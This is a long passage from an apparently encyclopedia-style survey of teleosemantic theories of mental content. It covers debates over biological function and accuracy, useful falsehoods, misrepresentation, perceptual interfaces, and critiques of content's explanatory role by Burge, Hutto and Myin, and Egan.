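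Physicists act on beliefs about quarks, but this may not be enough to give the beliefs their content. Suppose a physicist believes that protons contain quarks and builds a detector to get a certain reading. The physicist succeeds if the detector gives that reading, which might happen even if the theory of quarks were false. If the physicist instead wants to find out what protons contain, a desire-first theory must first explain the content of that desire, which is also about something remote from ordinary needs.

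Defenders of teleosemantics can again appeal to simpler concepts. Papineau's example is the thought that old tables make good toothpicks, which may never have occurred to anyone before. The thought gets its content from the concepts it combines and from the function of the system that combines them. Perhaps physicists build up the concept of a quark in the same way, from concepts such as "part", "smaller than" and "cause". Millikan's derived functions are another possible source of content, since a mechanism that evolved to recognise faces can acquire the function of recognising a particular face. This idea is easier to apply to faces than to quarks, which nobody can recognise by looking. Other naturalistic theories of content share the problem, as none yet explains clearly how people think about quarks, or even about carburettors.

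## Whether accuracy is a norm separate from biological function

Theories based on past success use practical results to explain what makes a representation true. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge argues that this can't work for perception, because of what he calls a "root mismatch" between accuracy and biological success. Graham (2014), in *The Function of Perception*, and Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, both reconstruct the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

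1. A trait's biological functions are contributions to survival and reproduction, which are practical matters.
2. Accuracy is a match between a perceptual state and the world. The match does nothing for an animal by itself, and only the behaviour that the state leads to can help.
3. So representing accurately is not a biological function, and an inaccurate state has not, just by being inaccurate, failed to perform one.
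4. So biological function can't provide the standard by which perception is accurate or inaccurate.

Burge still thinks accuracy is a natural standard. According to Vicente, Burge holds that this standard applies to perceptual states regardless of anyone's attitude toward it, but that nothing more basic explains it.

Burge's example is a rabbit-like animal with a danger detector that mostly gives false alarms. Each alarm makes the animal run, and the exercise makes it better at escaping from real predators. When there is no danger, the alarm is inaccurate, but Burge thinks no biological function has failed.

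### Pumping blood and matching snow

Graham agrees that accuracy doesn't help an animal by itself, but denies that something must help by itself to be a function. If it had to, only things like feeding, fleeing, fighting and reproducing would be functions. Pumping a fluid isn't useful by itself, but it is a function of the heart because of what it contributes inside a body. Graham's closest comparison is the polar bear's white fur, which hides the bear from its prey by matching the snow. Accuracy and camouflage are both matches between part of an animal and its surroundings, and both are useful only because of how the animal lives.

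Graham adds that the detector in Burge's example could have two functions, making the animal exercise and representing danger. When it gives a false alarm, it fulfills the first function but not the second. Exercise alone would not be enough, since an animal that misjudged where the danger was might run into the predator.

Vicente reaches a similar conclusion from Dretske's theory. Suppose a state in an animal's brain tends to occur when something nearby changes suddenly, and the state comes to trigger flight. If selection preserves this arrangement, the state acquires the function of indicating sudden changes as well as the function of causing flight, and it can fail at one while performing the other. Vicente also points out that Burge accepts that simple sense organs have the biological function of carrying information. But carrying information is no more useful in itself than accuracy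 is, so Burge's argument would rule out that function too.

A consumer-based theory can reject the argument's conclusion even if accuracy is not a function. Shea distinguishes a trait's functions, which are effects, from its success conditions, which explain how those effects came to help. On Millikan's theory, for example, the vervets' call is true when an eagle is present, although the eagle's presence is not a function of the call. Functions can therefore determine what would make a state accurate, even if being accurate is not itself a function.

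Burge's position is strongest where perception has no biological role. Graham imagines an animal whose species has evolved to be immobile. It has no predators, takes in food as a plant does and reproduces asexually, so its perceptions no longer affect anything it does. If they can still be accurate or inaccurate, accuracy does not depend on any function they have now. A defender of teleosemantics could answer that the perceptions get their content from selection long ago, or that they no longer have content. Graham doesn't need to choose between these answers, because Graham's aim is to show that accuracy is a function of perception, not that functions explain content.

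### Reliable accuracy as a function

Graham holds that human perceptual systems, and vision especially, have the function of producing *reliably* accurate representations. The main evidence is how vision scientists explain what vision is for. Graham quotes Stephen Palmer, who writes in a textbook that vision is useful because it gives accurate information about things while they are still at a safe distance.

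Reliability is a requirement beyond having a function, since some things, like sperm, rarely perform their function. A heart, by contrast, has to pump all the time to be of any use. Graham thinks most perceptual systems are like hearts in this respect, but that danger detectors, which give many false alarms, are an exception.

This is plausible as a claim about human vision, but it can't by itself explain what visual states represent. A state must represent something before it can represent it accurately, so representing accurately can't be the function that gives the state its content. Teleosemantic theories have to describe the content-giving function without mentioning accuracy, as Neander's and Millikan's do.

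### Lucky success and useful falsehood

Papineau considers the related objection that representations often perform their biological functions despite being false. Frequent false alarms are no problem for his view because they bring no benefit, but two other kinds of case need an answer.

An animal can succeed by luck while acting on a false belief. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream, not knowing that it has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. The monkey's thirst mechanism has achieved its end of getting water, but its belief has not performed its specific function, which is to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. Papineau compares this to a camouflaged insect that delights a child, whose laughter scares away a bird. The insect survives, but its camouflage has not done its job of hiding it.

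This reply is convincing, and it also applies to bees that follow a mistaken dance and happen to find nectar. The reply depends on distinguishing the function of a belief from the function of whatever uses it.

The harder case is a belief that is useful *because* it is false. Papineau's example is "depressive realism", the idea that most psychologically healthy people overestimate their social standing, while those who judge it accurately tend to be depressed. Papineau supposes, without claiming it is true, that the flattering belief has the function of making people more enterprising. If so, it performs this function in people of low status only because they wrongly think their status is high.

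Papineau concedes that such a belief serves a biological function by being false, and that this seems to conflict with teleosemantics. The belief is true if the person's status is high, yet it serves this function when their status is low. He answers that the belief has two functions, just as large earlobes might help both with hearing and with regulating body temperature. One is to raise self-esteem. The other is to guide the person towards whatever they currently want, and only this one determines content. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100, believing they are popular, is likely to be disappointed if the belief is false.

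The concession means that Papineau can't say a belief is true whenever it performs a biological function. He also needs a reason why one function determines content and the other doesn't. He seems to have one, because beliefs in general guide action, while only a few raise self-esteem. The flattering belief is also built from concepts, such as status, that people use in many other beliefs.

This answer would not work for a simple signal with a single use. If looking up had helped vervets only when no eagle was near, Papineau's theory would imply that the call meant "no eagle", so the call would have been true whenever it helped. For a representation to be useful because it is false, something other than that usefulness must give it its content.

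### Malfunction and misrepresentation

Nothing is wrong with the monkey that walks to the dry stream. In fog, a person with healthy eyes can also mistake a post for someone standing by the road. Misrepresentation therefore doesn't require damage, and damage doesn't always lead to misrepresentation. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, gives the example of someone who falls because an optical illusion makes the twelve steps outside their house look like ten. Sudden double vision from a neural accident could also make them fall. If we add someone whose damaged vision is right by chance, there are four possibilities:

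| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Healthy vision** | Twelve steps look like twelve | An illusion makes twelve steps look like ten |
| **Damaged vision** | Damage makes every flight look like ten steps, and this one has ten | A neural accident causes double vision |

In 1998 the philosopher John Haugeland argued that biological norms can't allow for mistakes by a healthy animal. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most yellow butterflies were poisonous where the birds evolved. According to Haugeland, we have no biological grounds for saying that a healthy bird has mistaken a rare harmless yellow butterfly for a poisonous one. Toribio answers that the bird uses yellow as a sign of poison, so it has made a mistake even though nothing in it has malfunctioned.

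Some theories allow this answer and others don't. On Millikan's theory, the bird's state represents poison, because avoiding yellow butterflies helped when they were poisonous. The state is therefore false. On Neander's theory, the bird's visual state represents something yellow, so it is accurate.

Neander's view of malfunction partly explains this kind of result. According to Papineau, Neander assumed in 1995 that traits in a healthy animal can't malfunction merely because the environment is unhelpful. On this assumption, a healthy frog that snaps at a flying speck of mud can't be in error, so its signal must represent something the speck really is. *Sensory malfunctions, limitations, and trade-offs* also lists Neander among the philosophers who hold that the senses are in error only when they fail to do what they were selected to do. Papineau and Millikan both reject Neander's 1995 assumption.

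The fog is a problem for the 1995 view if "malfunction" means that something is damaged. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word more broadly, for any failure of a trait to perform its function, even when the trait is capable of performing it. In this sense, a healthy eye can malfunction in fog. Neander's later theory needs only this broader sense to allow for errors in healthy vision, such as seeing a grey patch as red. Rubner (2024) argues further that some actual perceptual states are inaccurate whenever they occur in normal conditions, and that theories like Millikan's and Neander's can accommodate them.

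Even on the broader idea, misrepresentation is not the same as malfunction. The person who sees ten steps in every flight is right about a flight that has ten, although their visual system is not responding to the number of steps. It is better to say that functions determine what a state represents, and that the state is accurate if things are as it represents them.

Some philosophers still understand misrepresentation as a kind of dysfunction. Bielecka and Marcinów (2017), in *Mental Misrepresentation in Non-human Psychopathology*, suggest that a delusion can be functional locally, because it helps an animal keep itself going, but dysfunctional overall when judged by what its ancestors' representations were selected to do. This account may suit mental illness, but it fits ordinary mistakes less well. In one of their examples, a person who is wrong about the schedule waits at a stop that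 buses no longer use, and nothing in that person needs to be malfunctioning.

### Whether correctness implies an "ought"

Toribio thinks that biological theories can explain the bird's mistake but not a more serious kind. Suppose a trained logician knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St. Louis, yet says that St. Louis is larger than London. We can ask the logician for reasons and say that the logician should have done better, which we can't say of the bird. Toribio calls this "cognitive error" and thinks the hard problem of normativity is to explain it in naturalistic terms.

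Shea holds that the difference between correct and incorrect representation is descriptive and does not prescribe what anyone ought to do, at least for animal signals and for brain states other than a person's own beliefs. This difference still needs explaining, because correct representation helps to explain why behaviour succeeds. Since functions are descriptive too, teleosemantics can try to explain correctness without deriving an "ought" from an "is", which David Hume warned against.

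Other philosophers hold that content is inherently normative. *Norms of Intentionality* defends this view by comparing beliefs and desires to maps and plans. Joe draws a map of Eugene, Oregon, from memory, while José, a city planner, draws a plan for changing the city. By coincidence, the two drawings are alike, molecule for molecule. Where they differ from the actual city, Joe's map is wrong, but José's plan is not, because it shows what the city is meant to become. The drawings differ in content because different standards apply to them. In the same way, a state is the belief that snow is white partly because it ought, in some sense, to occur only if snow is white.

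In *Against Content Normativity* (2009), Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss object that this leads to a regress. *Norms of Intentionality* reports their argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. If norms are essential to content, they must guide our thinking.
2. To be guided by a norm, a thinker has to follow it intentionally.
3. Following a norm intentionally requires states that already have content, such as an intention to comply with it.
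4. Those states need norms for their own content, which the thinker would also have to follow, and so on without end.

*Norms of Intentionality* rejects the first step of the regress argument. The standards for a map apply to the map without guiding it, since a map can't follow instructions. If the norms for beliefs work the same way, a belief can have content without anyone following them, and the regress never starts. A belief can't do anything to comply with its norm, but for the same reason this is no objection.

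The reply works, but it brings the view much closer to Shea's. Both sides now accept that the standard for a belief is not an instruction to the believer. They still disagree about whether to call such a standard an "ought", but that matters much less to teleosemantics than whether past selection can explain why the standard applies. The reply also does not solve Toribio's problem, because criticising the logician requires appealing to the evidence they had and their ability to reason from it, as well as to the falsity of what they said.

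Papineau's example of the flattering belief about status shows that whether a belief is correct does little to settle what a person ought to believe. The belief is incorrect if the person's status is low, but whether they ought to give it up also depends on how much the encouragement matters to them and on whether they are about to spend money on entering a popularity contest.

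## Whether perception represents fitness-relevant properties or objective structure

The flattering belief about status can be useful even when it is false, and some philosophers and scientists suspect that much of perception is similar. Selection favours animals that respond to things in useful ways, which may only require an animal to register whether something is good or bad for it. If so, perception might not represent properties that things have independently of the perceiver, such as temperature or saltiness. It might also fail to preserve their structure, meaning the relations among them, such as 30°C lying between 20°C and 40°C.

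### The skin's temperature sensors

Akins (1996), in *Of Sensory Systems and the 'Aboutness' of Mental States*, argued that the senses do not work as philosophers usually suppose. UC San Diego's *What is Represented in the Brain?*, a set of lecture slides, lists three assumptions of what Akins calls the traditional view:

1. Each sensory signal goes reliably with what it represents.
2. Relations among the signals preserve relations among the things they represent.
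3. The senses report what is there without adding an interpretation of their own.

The skin's temperature sensors seem to violate all three. One kind responds to warmth and another to cold. Each fires fastest at a certain temperature and more slowly on either side of it, so the same firing rate can occur at two different temperatures. The sensors also exaggerate changes. When the skin warms, the warm sensors fire in a burst before settling at a new steady rate. Some parts of the body have many more sensors than others. The post *extreme temperature sensitivity of the face* reproduces the abstract of a 1998 journal article that measured 60 adults' sensitivity to warming and cooling. Sensitivity varied about 100-fold over the body and was greatest near the mouth.

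Akins calls such systems narcissistic, because their signals depend on what a temperature means for the body. She doesn't consider this a defect, since an animal needs a warning before heat damages its skin more than it needs an exact reading. Similarly, according to UC San Diego's slides, a bacterium following a chemical needs to detect whether the concentration is rising or falling, but not the concentration itself.

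Akins sometimes concludes that these systems don't represent anything. But that follows only if representation requires what the traditional view assumes, and teleosemantic theories don't require it. If you hold one hand in water at 40°C and the other in water at 20°C, then put both in water at 30°C, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. If the sensors' signals represent the temperature of the water, at least one of them is wrong. But if their function is to show whether the skin is gaining or losing heat, both are right, because the first hand is cooling down and the second is warming up. You would be mistaken only if you then concluded that the water is cooler on one side of the bowl.

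A group of sensors can also distinguish temperatures that a single sensor can't. Paricio-Montesinos and colleagues reported in 2020 that mice lacking a protein for sensing cold could not perceive warmth either. Warmth normally activates some nerve fibres and silences others, and these mice lacked the fibres that warmth silences. So an ambiguous signal from one kind of sensor doesn't show that the animal's perception of temperature is ambiguous.

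### Percepts as icons

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman goes much further than Akins and compares percepts to icons on a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue and in the corner of the screen, but the file itself has no colour or position on the screen. The icon is useful because it hides the computer's workings and lets the user work. Hoffman thinks selection has shaped perception in the same way, and that even the objects we see in space are part of the interface. He supports this with evolutionary simulations. A review titled *The Case Against Reality* quotes his description of a spoon as an icon "describing potential payoffs and how to get them".

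An icon can be accurate without resembling what it stands for, however. An icon showing that a printer is ready is correct when the printer is ready and incorrect when it is unplugged. Teleosemantics can treat percepts the same way. A percept that guides an animal towards a payoff can represent the condition on which the payoff depends, and it is accurate only if that condition holds.

Male Australian jewel beetles try to mate with brown beer bottles, whose shiny surface resembles a female's wing cases. Hoffman takes this as evidence that the beetles' perception relies on useful shortcuts instead of the truth. On a consumer-based theory, the beetle's percept represents a female, so it is false of the bottle. Jonathan Cohen has suggested that it may instead correctly represent a shiny brown surface, as an informational theory would imply. The two theories disagree about whether the percept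 is mistaken, but both treat it as representing something in the world.

### Choosing water by its salt

Suppose an animal does best on water with 4 to 6 grams of salt per litre. Its sense of taste produces percept M when the salt is in this range, and percept E when there is too little or too much. The animal drinks when it has M and moves on when it has E.

On a consumer-based theory, M means that the water is suitable, because that is what made drinking it beneficial. On an informational theory, M means that the water contains 4 to 6 grams of salt per litre, because that is what the animal's sense of taste has the function of responding to. Five pools show how these contents can be true or false:

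| Pool | Percept | True if the content is about suitability? | True if the content is about salt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gram per litre | E | Yes | Yes |
| 5 grams per litre | M | Yes | Yes |
| 9 grams per litre | E | Yes | Yes |
| 1 gram, plus a mineral that tastes like salt | M | No | No |
| 5 grams, plus a tasteless poison | M | No | Yes |

The last row assumes that poisoned water counts as unsuitable, which raises the same problem as the infected fly. In the first three pools, the percepts are true on both theories, but they don't preserve the order of the salt levels. Ranking M above E puts the pool with 5 grams above the pool with 9, and ranking E above M puts the pool with 1 gram above the pool with 5.

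Conversely, perception can preserve structure without being true. Suppose another animal has a separate percept for each whole number of grams, and an injury makes every reading 2 grams too high, so that it perceives 1, 5 and 9 grams as 3, 7 and 11. The order and the differences are intact, but every percept is false, provided that the percepts keep the contents they had before the injury.

Teleosemantic theories differ in how much structure they require. Millikan's mapping rules require representations to vary systematically with what they represent. The first animal can meet this requirement without a rule that covers degrees of saltiness, because M at one place and time represents suitable water at that place and time. Neander's requirement that similar states represent similar values fits the second animal better, since the first has the same percept for 1 gram and 9 grams. Perhaps a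 system with only two states is too simple for that requirement to apply.

### Whether food for frogs is an objective property

A property can depend on an animal's body without depending on what the animal perceives or believes. Whether a fly is food for frogs depends on the fly's chemistry and the frog's digestion, and a fly that no frog ever sees is still food for frogs. So "suitable" and "food for frogs" are not subjective just because they depend on the animal, though they may seem less objective than "5 grams per litre" and "small and dark". Similarly, solubility is not subjective just because sugar dissolves in water but not in oil. "Small and dark" is relational too, because things are small compared with other things and dark compared with their background.

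So percepts of suitability or food can be true of the world in the ordinary sense. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez (2019) follows the literature on Hoffman's view and uses "truth" only for facts that don't depend on the perceiver. He notes that someone who doubts that perception tracks such facts can still accept that it tracks truths about what is useful. Both sides can therefore agree that perception represents some truths, and part of their dispute is about which ones.

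The two kinds of property still differ in practice, because a signal is easier to reuse when it represents properties that don't depend on the animal's current needs. If a population of frogs lost the ability to digest flies, flies would stop being food for them without changing in any way. A signal that meant "food" would then be useless for catching flies, but one that meant "small, dark and moving" could still help the frogs avoid stinging insects.

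Relational contents can also be too general. Martínez suspects that, on Millikan's theory, the frog's signal represents only something good for frogs, rather than food. That content would be just as objective, but a biologist would learn much less from it about how the frog lives.

### How usefulness can favour truth

Edelman (2014), in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, accepts Hoffman's premise that perception is an interface, but argues that perception can be truthful about relations and that evolution should favour this. Martínez shows how that could happen by building on a model by Hoffman and colleagues, in which an animal chooses among three items. Each item has a detectable value *d* between 0 and 1, such as the colour of a banana as it ripens from green to yellow to black. The animal's visual system converts each value into one of four signals,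 and the animal takes the item with the highest-ranking signal.

If the payoff always increases with *d*, the best signals preserve the order of the values. But bananas are best when yellow, so Martínez also considers a payoff that peaks in the middle:

*u*(*d*) = exp(−(*d* − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.15²))

Signals that preserve the order now yield at most 0.48 on average, because they lead the animal to take a black banana with a payoff near zero over a greenish one with a payoff of 0.41. The best signals yield 0.67. They group values by payoff, so one signal can stand for both green and black.

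Much of this gap comes from the rule that the animal must take the highest-ranking signal. Suppose it had three signals, for low, middle and high values, and preferred the middle one. If all values are equally likely and the middle signal covers 0.32 to 0.68, the animal would earn about 0.63 while preserving the order. It would earn the same with only two signals, "middle" and "not middle", like the animal choosing water, so distinguishing low from high neither helps nor harms it here.

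Martínez argues that such distinctions become useful when the best response depends on something else as well. Some bark beetles choose trees by both their odour and the colour of their bark. In Martínez's model, a beetle on dark bark does best with an odour of about 0.2, and a beetle on light bark does best with about 0.8. The two kinds of bark are equally common, and the beetle can see which kind it is on. It can therefore prefer the lowest odour signal on dark bark and the highest on light bark. The average payoffs are:

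| How the signals group odours | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| By their payoff on one kind of bark | 0.40 |
| By their payoff on both kinds at once | 0.44 |
| In order, from low to high | 0.66 |

Signals that preserve the order do about 50 per cent better than the best alternative. The beetle's sense of smell has no information about the bark, so it can't sort odours by how useful they are on this occasion. The beetle does better with signals about the odour itself, which it can combine with what it sees.

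The result holds only if odour alone does not determine the payoff, the beetle gets the missing information in another way, and the best odours for the two kinds of bark differ by more than about 0.15. If they are closer than that, signals that follow the payoff win again, as in Hoffman's model. Real bark beetles may not meet all of these conditions. Martínez reports experiments suggesting that they accept a tree if it has the right odour and dark bark, and otherwise move on. That rule combines two senses, but it doesn't give the beetle a use for different odours on different trees.

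"Truth" in this model means preserving order, and the salt example showed that this isn't enough to make a percept true. But the model also supports the view that a consumer-based theory could assign a signal the same content as an informational theory. A low odour signal leads the beetle to accept a tree with dark bark and reject one with light bark, so it can't simply mean "suitable tree". The low odour explains why both responses succeed, so the theory could take the signal to mean "low odour". The signal could still mean something like "suitable if the bark is dark and unsuitable if it is light", but this content would get longer with each new use, while "low odour" would stay the same.

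The animal choosing water might develop in the same way. Suppose it needs saltier water after sweating and fresher water after a salty meal. Taste alone could no longer sort water into suitable and unsuitable. Separate percepts for low, middle and high salt would then be useful, because the animal could combine them with signals about the state of its body.

### Combining selected functions with structural resemblance

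Pain and Mann argue that a theory of the brain may need both selected functions and structural resemblance. They apply this to predictive processing, the theory that the brain contains layers of models that constantly predict sensory input. When the input differs from a prediction, an error signal passes up to the model that made the prediction. The brain can reduce the error by changing the model or by acting to make the prediction come true.

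On their account, the models get their content by resembling the world. A campus map resembles the campus in its layout, so two buildings that are closer together than another two on the map are also closer on the ground. A brain's models would instead resemble the world in their causal relations and probabilities. In a rat trained to press a lever for food, for example, how the model's variables for the lever and the food affect each other might mirror how pressing the lever produces food. The model's starting assumptions might also match how common working levers are.

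The signals between the models get their content from selected functions, as in Millikan's theory, with one model as the sender and another as the receiver. Pain and Mann give the example of waking at night and seeing a sinister figure in the corner. The brain's predictions represent a figure, but they are false because the thing in the corner is a pile of clothes on a chair. Turning on the light produces input that doesn't match the predictions. The resulting error signals represent the size of the mismatch, so they represent how wrong another representation was.

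Pain and Mann use two theories because cognitive scientists work with more than one idea of representation. In an experiment by Kiani and Shadlen, monkeys judged which way a pattern of dots was moving. They got a drink if they were right, but they could also choose a safe option that always gave about 80 per cent as much. To explain when the monkeys chose the safe option, we need states that represent the value of a reward. Selected functions are well suited to this because they depend on outcomes.

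But resemblance alone doesn't seem enough to determine what a model represents. A bad map of one city might look more like another city, but it would still be a map of the first. Something other than resemblance must make it a map of that city, or it could never be inaccurate. Pain and Mann can appeal to functions here too, because they say that a model has the function of accurately representing a particular part of the world, such as the lever. The function would then determine what the model represents, and the resemblance would make it accurate. This brings their view closer to Shea's, on which a structural correspondence matters only if the system uses it to produce successful outcomes.

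Pain and Mann accept that it isn't settled whether brains contain such layers of models. If they do, a model can carry information that no single signal does, because it combines signals from several models below it. This bears on Akins's doubt that the senses can decode their own responses. If one hand has been in hot water and the other in cold, and both are then put in the same bowl of water, a model could predict the signals from both by assigning one temperature to the water and a different one to each hand. It could also predict that the difference between the hands will fade if they stay in the bowl. Each sensor would still respond to what is happening to its own patch of skin, but the model would represent the temperature of the water.

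## Arguments that there is no such content, or that it explains nothing

Akins sometimes concluded that the skin's temperature sensors represent nothing. Other critics have reached similar conclusions about bacteria and plants, all creatures without social practices such as making claims, or much of what neuroscientists call representation. Most of them accept that selection gave these systems functions, but deny that such functions provide content or that the content explains anything.

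### Bacteria and plants

Tyler Burge, who also denies that biological function can explain accuracy, thinks teleosemantic theories imply that far too many organisms have representations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that we should credit an organism with representations only if doing so really helps explain its psychology. Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing has representations, and Shea's seems to imply that many plants and bacteria do. Burge thinks attributing representations to such simple organisms explains nothing.

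Dretske's magnetic bacteria illustrate the complaint that content explains nothing. When a bar magnet leads them away from the mud, the direction of the magnetic field already explains where they swim. Saying that the magnetosomes misrepresented the way to the mud seems to add nothing to this explanation.

Artiga accepts that even the simplest organisms have representations, and argues that Burge's objection begs the question. The charge seems fair if content is just the condition that explains a consumer's past success, as Millikan thinks. The explanation of the bacteria's success includes the location of the mud, which Millikan would call the content, even if the word "represent" is never used.

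Other philosophers prefer to make the theory stricter. Burge holds that a sensory system represents things only if it has constancy mechanisms, such as those that keep an object's apparent size stable as it approaches. Schulte requires these mechanisms in the producers of sensory representations, and adds that an organism can have other representations only if it has sensory ones. Toads qualify because they respond to an object's actual size at different distances, but the magnetic bacteria presumably don't qualify. Patrick Butlin instead requires an "active consumer", in which one process generates behaviour and a different process coordinates it with conditions in the environment. For example, hunger might start an animal foraging while a separate mechanism uses vision to steer it.

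Either requirement only limits which states represent anything, so it would answer Burge's objection without changing how Millikan or Neander work out what a state represents. Schulte's requirement also has a use besides excluding bacteria, since Schulte already uses constancy to explain why a perceptual state represents an object and not the light reaching the eye.

### Whether functions can make a state true or false

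Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin call the difficulty of explaining content in naturalistic terms the "Hard Problem of Content". They accept that a fly can reliably cause a state in a frog, that the state can make the frog snap, and that selection can favour this arrangement. They also accept that the state is directed at flies and that something has gone wrong when the frog snaps at a pellet. But they deny that the state is ever true or false. They think only creatures with certain social practices have states with content.

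Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, find two requirements in this argument:

1. *Truth:* a state with content can be true or false.
2. *Intensionality:* a state with content represents its object in a particular way, so two states can represent the same object differently.

Mann and Pain argue that teleosemantics meets the truth requirement. Hutto and Myin assume that it has to construct content by adding functions to correlations. Smoke correlates with fire, but a puff of smoke without fire isn't false. A state with the function of correlating with flies can fail to perform that function, but critics deny that this failure makes the state false. Mann and Pain allow that this could be a fair objection to Dretske and Neander, although Neander argues at length that correlation and function are enough.

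Millikan's mapping rules depend on how sender and receiver have evolved to fit each other, so they are not correlations. A rule gives each signal a condition that should hold, and the signal is true if the condition holds, however the signal came about. If a cell in the frog's visual system fires by accident just as a fly passes, its signal is still true.

John Haugeland doubted that biology could allow for an error that a whole species makes. In another version of his butterfly example, the birds' detector for yellow also responds to a pattern of red and green stripes, although butterflies with this pattern are generally edible. Every healthy bird avoids them, so according to Haugeland we have no biological grounds for saying the birds mistake the stripes for yellow. Millikan's theory does provide grounds for saying the birds are wrong about poison, since if their state represents poison,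 it is false of nearly every striped butterfly. Haugeland thought that real representation also requires a commitment to objects' behaving consistently, which someone might show by checking a colour in several ways. Mann and Pain answer that such a commitment might itself depend on functions, including those acquired through learning or culture.

Since both sides agree about how the frog works and how it can fail, Mann and Pain suspect the dispute about truth could be purely verbal. To show that it isn't, critics need to identify something truth requires that mapping rules don't provide. Mann and Pain find that only Hutto and Myin offer a definite candidate, which is intensionality.

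To see why intensionality might matter, suppose Fred reads that Mark Twain has died and hardly reacts. Later he hears that his neighbour Sam Clemens has died, and he is upset. Twain and Clemens were the same man, so Fred's two beliefs are true under the same condition. If that condition is all there is to a belief's content, content can't explain why only the second piece of news upset him. The traditional solution, from Gottlob Frege, is that each belief presents the man in a different way. Hutto and Myin argue that past selection can't supply these ways of presenting things.

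Mann and Pain reply that Fred's two beliefs can differ without differing in content. Millikan proposes that people have mental structures, which she calls unicepts, for recognising a thing when they meet it again and collecting what they learn about it. Fred has two unicepts for one man. He connects one with the name "Twain" and some famous novels, and the other with the name "Clemens" and a face he knows from the street. The grocer's news upsets him because it involves the second unicept.

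This reply deals with the two names, but Hutto and Myin also draw on Fodor's argument that selection can't determine under which description the frog represents its prey. Here the rival contents do have different truth conditions, so this part of their objection is the familiar problem of indeterminacy, which unicepts don't help to solve.

### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan thinks that brains contain structures we can reasonably call representations, but that their content does not help explain behaviour. In a precis of *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Egan makes three claims: there is no special relation between a mental state and what it is about; the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none; and people always attribute content for some practical purpose of their own.

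Teleosemantics can accept Egan's claim that content could have been different. She is rejecting the view that mental states are "essentially intentional", which she defined in *How to think about mental content* as the view that a state with a different content would be a different type of state. Teleosemantics also allows the same type of state to have a different content. If the vervets that moved to an island without eagles came to use their eagle call for falling branches, the same sound would have a new content. Egan's other two claims do conflict with teleosemantics.

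Egan's main examples come from computational theories of the brain. In David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage of processing calculates how sharply light intensity changes from point to point across an image. In a much simplified version, the intensities along a line might be 10, 10, 10, 50 and 50. The differences between neighbours are then 0, 0, 40 and 0, and the 40 marks a possible edge. Egan calls these numbers the mathematical content of the brain states involved. The calculation would be the same if the numbers measured loudness.

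To explain how this calculation helps an animal see, the theory must include facts about the animal's surroundings, such as that sharp changes in light usually occur at the edges of objects. Egan argues that these facts complete the explanation. Scientists may also say that a state represents an edge, but this is a "gloss", an informal description that is useful for classifying the system's results as accurate or mistaken.

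In *Content is pragmatic* (2020), Egan argues that even Shea's theory relies on such a gloss. Shea holds that the frog's signal represents a nutritious flying object, not a small dark thing. If we explain the frog's success by the signal's correlation with small dark things, we must add that such things are usually nutritious, a step we don't need if we start from nutritious objects. Egan replies that the signal's correlations with both, and with flies, are equally objective, and that theorists prefer the more direct explanation for convenience. She suggests that "fly" is useful for explaining the frog's place in its environment, "food" for explaining its survival, and "small, dark, moving thing" for explaining how its prey-catching works.

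Replying to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea answers that what matters is which conditions caused the behaviour to persist, not how simple the explanation is. Ancestral frogs survived because there was a fly where the tongue landed, and the fly's black colour did not help them survive. Similarly, larger objects may usually be heavier, but their mass tips a scale, not their size. Shea also describes a rat that has a certain brain state whenever it is at one place in a maze, where there happens to be a black dot on the floor. Setting off in a particular direction led the rat to food because of where it was, not because of the dot.

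This is persuasive about the dot, but the frog is a harder case, because darkness helped to trigger the snaps that fed its ancestors. Shea identifies content with the conditions that made snapping succeed, while Neander identifies it with the conditions that the visual system responded to. Both sets of conditions are objective, so neither theory merely reflects a preference for simple explanations. But the reasons for choosing one set over the other still seem to depend on what we want content to explain, which is close to Egan and Bergman's view.

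Orlandi (2026), reviewing Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that uncertainty about what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests. Facts about how the mechanism works, and in what surroundings, rule out most candidate contents. The same kind of barometer can measure altitude in one device and tyre pressure in another, but it does measure something in each. Orlandi also doubts that "mathematical content" should be called content, since it is only a match between a system's states and a mathematical description. That seems right, but Egan could drop the term without changing the explanation.

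Egan also argues that we could leave content out of Shea's explanations. Shea thinks we need it to describe patterns that link many different inputs and movements to the same distant object. Egan answers that we can describe those patterns as correlations between brain states and the object. According to Shea, correlations don't explain why some of the results an animal reliably produces count as successes. For example, a frog that snaps at flies reliably gets fed and reliably uses energy, and only a history of selection singles out feeding as the success.

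If having content consists in having these correlations and this history of selection, then anyone who cites them in an explanation has already cited content, just as anyone who cites H₂O has already cited water. Egan could therefore add the history of selection to the explanation and leave out the word "represents" without showing that content explains nothing. She needs her argument about the frog's many correlations, because content can't consist in a particular relation if only our interests pick that relation out.

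Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, question whether Egan can treat the structures in the brain as real and their contents as a gloss. Neuroscientists find these structures by looking for activity that correlates with something they think the brain represents, such as a feature of an image. They then revise their ideas about the content and the structure together, perhaps concluding that a population of neurons carries the signal rather than a single cell. Mace and Roskies conclude that content belongs to the theory. Their argument shows that content is important in research, but scientists might need content to discover a mechanism without needing it to explain how the mechanism works. Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might describe the mechanism in purely causal terms.

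### Whether a state does the work of a representation

William Ramsey defends the reality of representations against arguments like Egan's, but thinks that scientists use the word too freely. On his view, a state must meet a "job description" to count as a representation, so we have to show that it works as one inside the system. Reliably responding to something is not enough. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* (Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito, 2020) illustrates Ramsey's point with skin, which darkens in the sun without representing it.

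A suntan is a useful test for teleosemantics because skin probably has the function of darkening in response to sunlight. Neander's response condition alone would therefore count a tan as representing the sun, but her restriction to sensory systems excludes it. Millikan can exclude it because no consumer uses the tan as a signal.

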